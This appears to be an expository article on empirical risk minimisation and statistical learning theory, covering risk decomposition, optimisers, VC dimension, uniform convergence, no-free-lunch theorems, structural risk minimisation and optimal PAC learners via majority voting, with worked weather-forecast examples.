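# Empirical risk minimisation and the limits of what it guarantees for learned models

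## What empirical risk minimisation is

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a rule for learning from data that selects, from a set of candidate models, one with the lowest average error on a given collection of examples. Fitting a straight line to measurements by least squares is a case of ERM, and so, in outline, is pretraining a large language model on text. Error on the given examples is only a stand-in for error on new ones, which is what matters. A weather model that reproduces last month's records is useless if it cannot forecast next month's weather. Most of the theory around ERM concerns how well a good fit to the given examples carries over to predictions on new ones.

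### Examples, losses and two kinds of risk

An example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and the output that a model should predict from it. Suppose someone records how the sky looks every morning and writes down in the evening whether it rained. Five days give five examples, where $x$ describes the morning sky and $y$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry.

| Day | Morning sky ($x$) | Rain ($y$) |
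|---|---|---|
| 1 | cloudy | 1 |
| 2 | cloudy | 1 |
| 3 | cloudy | 0 |
| 4 | clear | 0 |
| 5 | clear | 0 |

Some mornings in this town are foggy, but none of these five was.

A model $h$ maps each input to a prediction, here a number between 0 and 1 that is the forecast chance of rain. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction is on one example. Under the squared loss, $(h(x) - y)^2$, a forecast of 0.4 has a loss of 0.36 on a rainy day and 0.16 on a dry one. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models from which the learner may choose. In the weather example, one class is the constants, which forecast the same number $c$ every morning, and another is the tables, which hold a separate forecast for each kind of sky.

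The empirical risk of a model, also known as its training loss, is its average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat R_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

For the constant forecast 0.4 this comes to (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the distribution $D$ that produced the data:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

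The learner cannot compute the population risk because $D$ is unknown. The standard set-up assumes only that the training examples are drawn independently from $D$. For example, suppose half of all mornings are cloudy, a quarter clear and a quarter foggy, and rain follows 80% of the cloudy mornings and 20% of the others. It then rains on half of all days, and the constant forecast 0.4 has a population risk of 0.26. The generalisation gap, 0.02 in this example, is the population risk of the model the learner returns minus that model's empirical risk.

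### The rule and some familiar cases

In symbols, ERM returns

$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \hat R_n(h),$$

that is, any member of the class with the lowest empirical risk. Among the constants this is the average of the recorded outputs, 0.4. Among the tables it is the recorded frequency of rain for each sky, 2/3 for cloudy and 0 for clear, and the empirical risk falls to about 0.133.

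With the squared loss, ERM is the method of least squares. Maximum likelihood needs a different loss. Let the model assign a probability $p_h(y \mid x)$ to each possible output, and let the loss be $-\log p_h(y \mid x)$. The average loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{n}\log \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_h(y_i \mid x_i),$$

so the model with the lowest empirical risk is the one that gives the recorded outputs the highest joint probability. On the weather data the logarithmic loss leads to the same table as the squared loss, 2/3 and 0. The consequences are very different, though. Rain does sometimes follow a clear morning, the table gives that event probability zero, and $-\log 0$ is infinite. So the table has an average training loss of 0.38 (in natural logarithms) and an infinite population risk.

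Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, treats classification, regression and density estimation as the same problem with three different loss functions. Classification uses the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The best table for the five days forecasts rain when the sky is cloudy and a dry day when it is clear, and it is wrong on one of the five days. Because the 0–1 loss jumps between 0 and 1, learning algorithms usually minimise a smoother surrogate for it.

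Next-token prediction is maximum likelihood again, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) spells out. The text comes in tokens (words or pieces of words), the input is everything up to some point, the output is the token that comes next, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The five days could be five two-word texts: "cloudy rain" twice, "cloudy dry" once, "clear dry" twice. If the class contains every possible function, the minimiser is a table of frequencies, which Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, writes as

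$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by next})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}.$$

For "rain" after "cloudy" that is 2/3, as before. Real language models differ from this picture in two ways. First, the predictions within one document depend on one another, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out, so individual tokens are not independent examples. Second, real models do not fully match the frequencies in the table. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with the frequencies in their own training corpus, on a sample spread evenly over short and long, rare and common contexts. The match was almost perfect on about 20% of the sample and ranged from fair to very poor on the rest. The limited width of the output layer does not seem to be the reason. When Izzo fitted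 the same frequencies through a layer as narrow as that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, with no other restriction, the fit was far closer than even the largest models achieved. That test covered some 84,000 contexts, far fewer than the models saw in training, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

### Where the principle came from

Least squares and maximum likelihood are much older than the general rule. Its theory began in the late 1960s with Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in Moscow. They announced their first results in a short note in 1968 and published them in full in 1971. They studied how observed frequencies converge to probabilities for many events at the same time, which turned out to be the mathematics needed for ERM.

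Vapnik's 1991 paper *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* presented ERM to neural network researchers as an "induction principle", in which one replaces the unknown risk with its average over the sample, minimises that average, and assumes that the result comes close to minimising the true risk. Vapnik complained that the field had plenty of algorithms but no clear statement of the principle behind them, and so no way to ask when its assumption holds. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had found that it holds, in the limit of many examples, exactly when empirical risk converges to population risk for the whole class at once (uniform convergence).

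### Two things that the rule leaves open

ERM takes the hypothesis class as given. Someone has to choose it, and no procedure can avoid the choice by being clever with the data. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, state the relevant "no free lunch" theorem for two-way classification. For any learning rule that sees $m$ examples there is a distribution on which some model makes no errors at all, yet the rule's expected error is at least

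$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{2|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible inputs. With 5 examples and 1,000 possible inputs that is 0.4975, barely better than a coin. A learner can do well only by betting that some distributions will not occur, and the choice of class is such a bet.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) lists three aims for choosing the class of models. The class should contain models with low empirical risk, the gap between empirical and expected risk should be small across the class, and the minimisation should be feasible. A richer class helps with the first aim but makes the other two harder to meet. Vapnik proposed structural risk minimisation, which arranges classes in a nested sequence from small to large, applies ERM in each, and picks the class with the lowest sum of empirical risk and a penalty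 for size. In the 1991 paper, a five-layer network trained by plain ERM to recognise postal digits had a test error of 5.1%. Two ways of restricting the same architecture reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95%, a little over twenty fewer errors on 2,007 test digits. Practitioners today mostly skip the penalty and compare candidates on a validation set of examples kept out of training.

ERM also leaves ties unresolved. No foggy morning appears in the five days, so the fog entry of the table has no effect on the empirical risk. A table that forecasts 0 for fog and a table that forecasts 1 are both exact minimisers, and ERM permits either, but their population risks are 0.189 and 0.339 respectively. The best constant on the training data has a population risk of 0.26, so whether the richer class improves on it depends on the fog entry, which the data do not determine. Bottou and colleagues make the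 same point with a model that memorises the label of every training input and answers arbitrarily elsewhere. It minimises the empirical risk but has no guarantee on new inputs. Large neural networks have many such ties, and an optimiser's systematic preference among them is its implicit bias. A Bayesian learner instead averages the forecasts of all the models, weighting each by a prior and by how well it accounts for the data. With a uniform prior on each entry, this gives 3/5 for cloud, 1/4 for clear sky and 1/2 for fog.

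### Where the error comes from

Write $h^*$ for the best of all possible models, $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the best in the class, $\hat h$ for the exact empirical minimiser and $\tilde h$ for the model that the computer actually returns. The population risk of $\tilde h$ splits into four parts:

$$R(\tilde h) = R(h^*) + [R(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - R(h^*)] + [R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal{H}})] + [R(\tilde h) - R(\hat h)].$$

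The split into approximation and estimation error is standard. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the last term, optimisation error, to account for optimisers that stop before they reach the minimum. In the weather example, the class could be the constants, and the optimiser could start at 0 and stop early, at 0.3.

| Part | Value | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
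| Best attainable error, $R(h^*)$ | 0.16 | What the inputs record; a barometer reading might lower it |
| Approximation error | 0.09 | The class: a larger one lowers it |
| Estimation error | 0.01 | The class and the sample: a larger class tends to raise it, more examples lower it |
| Optimisation error | 0.03 | The optimiser and when it stops |
| Population risk of the returned model | 0.29 | |

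The estimation and optimisation errors add up to the excess risk, the amount by which the returned model's risk exceeds the lowest risk in its class. For the tables, the approximation error is zero because the true chances of rain are themselves a table. With exact minimisation, the estimation error is 0.029 or 0.179, depending on the fog entry. Bottou and Bousquet assume that each minimiser is unique, so their analysis does not include this dependence on ties.

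The optimisation error can be negative. If an optimiser started at 1 and stopped at 0.55, its population risk would be 0.2525, lower than the exact minimiser's 0.26, because 0.55 happens to be closer to the true frequency of rain. Early stopping is common for this reason, and Bottou and colleagues describe it as another way of limiting the class.

Which error term matters most depends on whether data or computing time is the main limit. If examples are scarce but computing time is not, the learner can make the optimisation error close to zero, leaving a trade-off between approximation error and estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limit, minimising the empirical risk roughly over more examples can work better than minimising it accurately over fewer.

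### Four optimisers

For a model with adjustable parameters $w$, gradient descent computes the gradient of the empirical risk, the direction in which it rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla \hat R_n(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. On the constants with $\eta = 1/4$, each step halves the distance to 0.4, so from 0 the forecast goes to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35. Every step needs a pass through all the data.

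Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Bottou and colleagues trace to Robbins and Monro, uses the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or in practice on a small batch. Each step takes little computation but is noisy. From a forecast of 0.4, with the same step size, a rainy day moves the forecast to 0.7 and a dry day to 0.2, so the step size has to shrink for the forecast to settle. For convex problems with linear models, Bottou and Bousquet found that the time SGD needs to reach a given accuracy does not depend, to leading order, on the number of examples. Gradient descent needs fewer steps for high accuracy, but each step takes more computation as the data set grows.

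Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$). It corrects both averages for starting at zero, then changes the parameter by $-\alpha\, m / (\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large and small gradients therefore move by similar amounts, roughly $\alpha$ at most. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the weights a little at each step, separately from the gradient.

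Muon updates whole weight matrices rather than single numbers. As *NorMuon* (2025) describes, it accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix and replaces that matrix with approximately the nearest one whose rows or columns are orthonormal. It usually does this with five rounds of a matrix polynomial, the Newton–Schulz iteration. This brings all the singular values of the update close to 1, so the step has about the same size in every direction that the momentum matrix contains. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) intend the method only for the matrices inside a network and leave embeddings, output layers and vectors to AdamW. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a write-up on speeding up the method, Muon reaches a given loss in fewer steps than AdamW, but each step takes more computation, and the developers of the language models Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5 trained them with Muon.

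## Why a low training loss can carry over to new data

A training loss is an average over a random sample, so it can estimate the population risk, much as a poll estimates an election result. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the model was chosen before the sample was drawn or by using the sample.

### A model fixed in advance and a model chosen from the data

Suppose someone writes down a model $h$ before drawing any examples. Its losses on the $n$ training examples are then independent random numbers with mean $R(h)$, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches $R(h)$ as $n$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, then

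$$P\big(|\hat R_n(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the right-hand side is about 0.013.

ERM returns whichever model had the lowest average loss on the training examples, so the law of large numbers argument for a model fixed in advance does not carry over to it. Suppose a million models have their predictions set by coin tosses, so that each has a population risk of about 1/2. On 20 examples, any one of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting every label right. The chance that at least one does so is about 61%, and ERM then returns a model with zero training loss. The law of large numbers holds for each of the million models, but on each training set a different few have a training loss far below their population risk, and ERM selects from those few.

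More data may never help a model that memorises its training labels. In an example from Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is +1 from 0.5 upwards and −1 below. A model that memorises its training labels and answers +1 to every other input is wrong on half of all new inputs, however many labels it has memorised.

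### Finitely many models

The way out is to require a small gap between empirical and population risk for every model in the class at once. If the class is finite, the union bound is enough: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality over the class gives

$$P\big(\text{some } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ has } |\hat R_n(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

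Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ shows that all the gaps are at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

On such a training set the excess risk of ERM is at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned} R(\hat h) &\le \hat R_n(\hat h) + \varepsilon \\ &\le \hat R_n(h_{\mathcal{H}}) + \varepsilon \\ &\le R(h_{\mathcal{H}}) + 2\varepsilon. \end{aligned}$$

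The first and third lines use the small gaps, and the second uses the fact that $\hat h$ has the lowest training loss in the class. The argument holds however ERM breaks ties. Two exact minimisers have the same training loss, so their population risks differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Five days of weather were too few for this to help, because one of the two tied tables had a gap of 0.206. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that the bound on the gaps also covers a model from an optimiser that stopped early, because it holds for the whole class, not only the minimiser.

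The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95% confidence the formula gives these figures:

| Class | Number of models | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model fixed in advance | 1 | 738 |
| A shortlist | 100 | 1,659 |
| A large finite class | 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
| A network with a billion 16-bit weights | at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | about 2.2 trillion |

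The last row uses the discretization trick described in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so even a class with continuous parameters is finite in practice. Each bit adds about 139 examples to the bound at this accuracy, and the network's weights take up 16 billion bits.

A test set works so well because the trained network does not depend on the test examples. As the first row shows, 738 of them are enough to estimate the network's risk to within 0.05, whatever the network's size. Comparing 100 trained candidates on a validation set takes 1,659 examples. The figure of 2.2 trillion is for a much stronger guarantee, which uses the training data alone and covers every possible setting of the weights.

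All these figures are for a gap $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, which allows an excess risk of up to 0.1. Limiting the excess risk to 0.05 requires halving $\varepsilon$, which takes about 14,000 examples for the million models.

### Shattering and VC dimension

Bounds based on counting models can greatly overstate how many examples are needed. Thresholds on a line, which predict 1 to the left of some point $a$ and 0 from there on, are easy to learn even though there are infinitely many of them. Suppose the true labels come from a threshold $a^*$, and a strip extends from $a^*$ on each side, just far enough to contain a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs. Once each strip contains a training example, every threshold that fits the data errs on at most $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. All $n$ examples miss a given strip with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. So $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$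 examples are enough to have one in each strip with probability at least $1-\delta$, which is 74 examples when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05.

A better measure of a class's size is how many different ways its models can label a set of inputs. A class *shatters* a finite set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some model in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

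Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can give a single input either label, but no threshold can label the left of two inputs 0 and the right one 1.

For lines in the plane, with either side allowed to be the 1 side, the VC dimension is 3. Take three points at the corners of a triangle. A line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on one side, which accounts for all eight labellings. Four points always defeat it. If one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can give it a label different from all three. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. (Three points in a row are not shattered either, but the definition needs only one set of three that is.)

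The VC dimension of a class of classifiers can differ from its number of parameters. The two are equal for intervals on a line, where both are two, and for upright rectangles in the plane, where both are four. But classifiers that take the sign of $\sin(\theta x)$ have one parameter and infinite VC dimension, because any finite number of inputs can be placed so that every possible labelling has a frequency $\theta$ that produces it.

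Past the VC dimension, the variety of labels grows much more slowly. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ inputs in at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i} \le \left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^d$$

ways, where the second form needs $n \ge d$. For lines and 100 points this is at most 166,751 labellings, out of about $10^{30}$ conceivable ones.

### The fundamental theorem

A class is learnable in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense if some rule reaches an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of examples that depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution. For two-way classification with the 0–1 loss, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning makes the following equivalent:

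- The class has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for the class, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.
- Every ERM rule learns the class.
- Some rule learns the class.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis connected VC dimension with uniform convergence in 1971, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth extended the connection to PAC learning in 1989. The three-line argument above shows that ERM succeeds when uniform convergence holds. The remaining steps are to show that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence and that no rule can learn a class of infinite VC dimension.

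For an infinite class, there is no finite list over which to take a union bound, because the population risk depends on a model's predictions everywhere. Symmetrisation avoids this problem. The outline below combines a lemma of Vapnik and Chervonenkis (step 1) with the pairing argument from Harvey's (2018) lecture notes, *Machine Learning Theory*.

1. Imagine a second sample of $n$ examples from the same distribution, the "ghost sample". If some model has a gap above $\varepsilon$ on the real sample, then with probability at least 1/2 its average losses on the two samples differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ (provided that $n\varepsilon^2 \ge 2$). It is therefore enough to bound the probability of such a difference and double it.
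2. The two averages depend only on the predictions at $2n$ inputs. However large the class, it can label these in at most $\tau(2n)$ ways, where $\tau$ is the maximum number of labellings, and Sauer's lemma limits $\tau$.
3. Pair the $i$-th real example with the $i$-th ghost example, and toss a coin to decide whether the two swap places. Swapping changes no probabilities, because both examples come from the same distribution. Now hold the pairs fixed, so that only the coins are random. For each labelling, the difference between the two averages is a mean of $n$ independent terms between −1 and 1, each equally likely to have either sign.
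4. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large difference for one labelling to $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$, and the union bound covers all $\tau(2n)$ of them.

Altogether,

$$P\Big(\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |\hat R_n(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 4\,\tau(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

If the VC dimension is finite, $\tau(2n)$ grows like a power of $n$ while the exponential shrinks much faster, so the bound goes to zero. But its constants are loose. For lines in the plane, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, the inequality requires about 128,000 examples, while sharper proofs give the same guarantee with far fewer.

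The theorem also requires a measurability condition on the class, which many statements of it leave out. Without it, ERM can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One...*, construct such a class on the interval from 0 to 1, and an ERM rule for it that fails at every sample size. The models are the empty set, the whole interval, and a chain of growing sets that each have probability zero. When every true label is 1, the rule typically returns a set from the chain that covers the training inputs, so it fits them all but is wrong on almost every new input. "Typically" here means that no event of probability below 1 contains all the training sets on which this happens. A similar example by Blumer and colleagues assumed the continuum hypothesis, while the new one needs only the standard axioms of set theory. Such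 cases do not arise for models stored on a computer, since those form a finite class.

### No free lunch

The remaining step is a no-free-lunch argument. Choose $2n$ inputs, label each by a fair coin flip, and let the data distribution be uniform over these labelled inputs. A learner with $n$ examples has seen the labels of at most half the inputs. The other labels are independent of everything it has seen, so each prediction on those inputs is wrong with probability 1/2. The expected error is therefore at least 1/4. This is an average over all labellings, so for at least one labelling the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more, even though a model that matches that labelling makes no errors. With $k$ inputs instead of $2n$, the bound becomes $1/2 - n/(2k)$, as Gerbelot and colleagues state.

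If a class shatters these $2n$ inputs, it contains a model for every labelling of them, so knowing the class does not help the learner. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters such a set for every $n$, so no number of examples is enough for all distributions. However, the difficult distribution changes with $n$, and a particular problem may not involve one like it, so such a class can still work well on that problem.

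David Wolpert, who proved early versions of these results, drew the more sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the claim with someone who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Of the eight possible histories, every prediction rule makes no mistakes in one, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one, so every rule is right half the time on average. But this average gives all eight histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that earlier mornings carry no information about later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant that assumption.

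No rule that takes only data as input can succeed on every problem. ERM also takes a hypothesis class as input, and its guarantee is relative to that class. This guarantee is enough to justify minimising the training loss rather than maximising it, so the limit on data-only rules doesn't support the stronger, sceptical conclusion that the choice is arbitrary.

### How fast the error falls

In the agnostic case, where the class may contain no perfect model, the number of examples needed for an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ is, up to constant factors,

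$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the realisable case, where some model in the class makes no errors, ERM needs at most about

$$\frac{d\ln(1/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

and no learner can manage with fewer than about $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, so ERM is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly doubles the data needed in the realisable case and quadruples it in the agnostic one.

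The realisable case needs fewer examples because a single mistake is enough to rule out a model. A model with a risk above $\varepsilon$ makes no mistakes on $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so for a finite class $\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. A class of a million models then needs 337 examples for a risk of 0.05, compared with 14,000 under the agnostic bound. When even the best model makes errors, ERM has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 30% from one of 35%, and random variation in the sample easily hides a difference of that size.

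### What the proofs assume

- *Independent examples.* Hoeffding's inequality and the coin tosses in the symmetrisation proof both need this. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery as a field where it fails, because chemists select by hand which compounds to test. Tokens from the same document are not independent either.
- *One fixed distribution.* The ghost sample comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and so must any new data to which the guarantee applies.
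- *A bounded loss.* If the loss ranges from 0 to $B$ instead of 0 to 1, the finite-class formula needs $B^2$ times as many examples. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, which is how the weather table could combine a training loss of 0.38 with an infinite population risk.
- *A class chosen before seeing the data.* Anyone who looks at the data first and then picks a class has really searched all the classes that they might have picked.

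### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) allows the data to choose the class without violating the last of these assumptions. Before seeing the data, the user lists classes $\mathcal{H}_1, \mathcal{H}_2, \ldots$ with finite VC dimensions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and gives each a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The uniform convergence bound then applies to each class with its own share $w_k\delta$ of the permitted failure probability. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in every class $\mathcal{H}_k$ has a gap of at most

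$$\varepsilon_k = c\sqrt{\frac{d_k + \ln(1/w_k) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. This $\varepsilon_k$ is the penalty that SRM adds to the training loss. The three-line argument works as before and bounds the population risk of the chosen model by

$$\min_{k,\; h \in \mathcal{H}_k} \big[R(h) + 2\varepsilon_k\big].$$

Not knowing the right class from the start adds only the term $\ln(1/w_k)$ to the penalty. In one special case, each model is its own class, and its weight halves for each additional bit in its description. The penalty then depends only on the length of the description, an idea that PAC-Bayes bounds develop further.

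SRM can also handle some classes of infinite VC dimension, such as boundaries given by polynomials of any degree, with one class in the list for each degree. The guarantee is weaker, because the number of examples needed depends on which class contains the best model, which the user does not know in advance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, proves that plain ERM cannot match even this weaker guarantee on any class of infinite VC dimension. The proof takes $2n$ shattered inputs and a reference model, and flips a third of the labels at random. Many inputs appear only once in the training set, and ERM copies the labels of these inputs, flipped or not. With probability above 1/45, its risk exceeds that of the reference model by at least 1/48, however large $n$ is.

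### What the theorems justify

Textbooks often present results like these as a mathematical case for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Sterkenburg accepts a conditional version that doesn't assume the truth is simple. If we want the training loss to be a reliable guide and ERM to find nearly the best model available, we have to keep the model class small, as measured by VC dimension. We can keep a weaker form of both guarantees for a richer class by dividing it up in advance and trading fit against capacity, which is a form of regularisation.

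The theorems do not identify the right classes or the right order for them. They provide no general reason to prefer a straight boundary to a curved one that fits equally well, since a user could have put the curved ones first. VC dimension is also a property of classes, not individual models, and a class of three extremely intricate models has a very small VC dimension. The 95% probability applies to the procedure before the data arrive. Concluding that a particular model with a low training loss has a 95% chance of a low population risk requires a further argument about how to interpret such guarantees.

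One objection is that this argument is circular, because SRM does well only if the simple classes happen to contain good models. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco found a similar dependence when they compared SRM with ERM on the union of a simple and a complex class. SRM had the better bound if the truth lay in the simple class, and ERM did otherwise. Sterkenburg replies that SRM gains more when a simple class contains a good model than it loses when none does. Suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights and 95% confidence. If the best model is already in class 25, the error term for SRM is about 56% of the one for ERM on the largest class. If the best model appears only in class 100, SRM's error term is about 2% larger than ERM's. SRM has the smaller error term for 95 of the 100 classes.

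Sterkenburg recognises that a bound 2% worse than a useless one is still useless, so the argument also relies on what the user can infer from the result. A low training loss in a class early in the list is good evidence that the model is sound. A high training loss in an early class, or a model from far down the list, suggests that the list was a poor choice and that the user should start again.

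This is a reasonable case for using SRM, but it compares upper bounds on error, and the rule with the better bound may not have the lower error. No one has proved that only rules that trade fit against capacity can have such guarantees, and Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. The argument does not extend to dropout or early stopping. It also does not explain why very large networks, including ones that can fit random labels, often predict well without an explicit penalty.

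## How many examples the rule needs, and learners that need fewer

In the realisable case, ERM guarantees error of order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$ after $n$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, and no learner can guarantee error below order $d/n$. For decades nobody knew whether a better learner could match the lower bound with high probability or whether a better proof would raise that bound. The logarithm turned out to come from ERM, and a vote among three ERMs removes it.

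### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and the correct label is always 0. The class contains the function that is 0 everywhere and the 1,000 functions that are 1 at a single input. Its VC dimension is 1, because no function in the class gives two inputs the label 1. Every training label is 0, so a single-input function fits the data as long as its input has not appeared. An ERM learner that breaks ties badly returns such a function whenever one fits, so its error stays at 1/1,000 until all 1,000 inputs have appeared.

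The waiting time is the coupon collector's problem. When $k$ points are still missing, the next new one takes $1000/k$ draws on average, so the whole set takes

$$1000\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 7{,}485$$

draws. The leading term is $1000 \ln 1000$, about 6,900. With $m$ points in place of 1,000, an error of $1/m$ persists for roughly $m \ln m$ draws, which makes the error after $n$ draws about $\ln(n)/n$ when $m$ is chosen to suit $n$. Functions that are 1 on at most $d$ points give the corresponding result for VC dimension $d$.

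Choosing the all-zero function in a tie would solve this particular problem, but a small change to the class defeats every tie-breaking rule. Suppose we remove the all-zero function and add a 1,001st input. The true function is 1 at one input that never occurs, and the other 1,000 are equally likely. The training labels are still all 0. A *proper* learner, one that always returns a member of the class, has to choose one input to label 1, and the training data give it no way to tell the unseen inputs apart. Averaged over the possible true functions, it chooses a wrong input at least half the time until the other 1,000 have all appeared. An *improper* learner can return the all-zero function, which is no longer in the class, and make no errors. So a learner that matches the lower bound on every class has to be improper, as *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) notes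 in its review of earlier lower bounds.

The logarithmic factor is unnecessary for some classes, such as thresholds on a line, where the two-strip argument needed only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$. Whether ERM needs the factor depends on the class's *star number*, the largest number of inputs for which, starting from some labelling, the class can flip any one label and leave the others alone. The star number is 2 for thresholds and 1,000 for the first single-point class. It is infinite for lines in the plane because, however many points are chosen on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. Earlier work, summarised by Hanneke and Xu (2024) in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, implies that the worst-case error of ERM falls as $1/n$ if the star number is finite, and as $\log(n)/n$ if it is infinite and the VC dimension is finite.

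### Removing the logarithm by voting

An algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 has an error of order $d/n$ for every class, but only on average over training sets. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gave the first learner with an optimal guarantee that holds with high probability, building on work by Hans Simon. Hanneke's algorithm runs ERM on many overlapping subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. To build the subsets, it divides the sample into four parts and makes three recursive calls, each of which subdivides the first part further. Each call leaves out a different one of the other three parts and adds the remaining two, whole, to all its training sets, so the part it leaves out is in every training set of the other two calls.

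Suppose the vote within one call is wrong on some region of inputs. The examples this call left out are fresh data for it, so a fair share of them fall in that region. The ERMs in the other two calls have fitted the correct labels of those examples, so they are rarely wrong in the same region. The overall majority can be wrong only where the vote of at least one call is wrong and many ERMs from the other calls are wrong too.

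The number of subsets grows as about $n^{0.79}$, reaching $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ for $4^{10}$ examples (a little over a million). Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a much older method, performs equally well. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws each training set at random from the sample, with replacement, and also takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem needs only 316 such sets for the same million examples at 95% confidence.

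Aden-Ali and colleagues then studied what may be the simplest improper learner, which splits the data into three equal parts, runs the same ERM on each, and takes the majority vote. This can help even though each ERM sees only a third of the data. An example is the first single-point class, with an ERM that always picks the lowest-numbered point it has not seen. After 6,000 draws, there is about a 92% chance that one ERM with all the data still has an unseen point to pick and is therefore wrong. Three ERMs with 2,000 draws each are all practically certain to be wrong, but the majority is wrong only if two of them pick the same point, which happens about 20% of the time.

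The general proof follows the same idea. Let $p_x$ be the probability, over random training sets, that ERM is wrong at input $x$. The expected error of one ERM is the average of $p_x$. Two ERMs with separate data are both wrong at $x$ with probability $p_x^2$, and the majority needs two wrong votes out of three possible pairs, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error of the majority}] \le 3\,\mathbb{E}_x[p_x^2].$$

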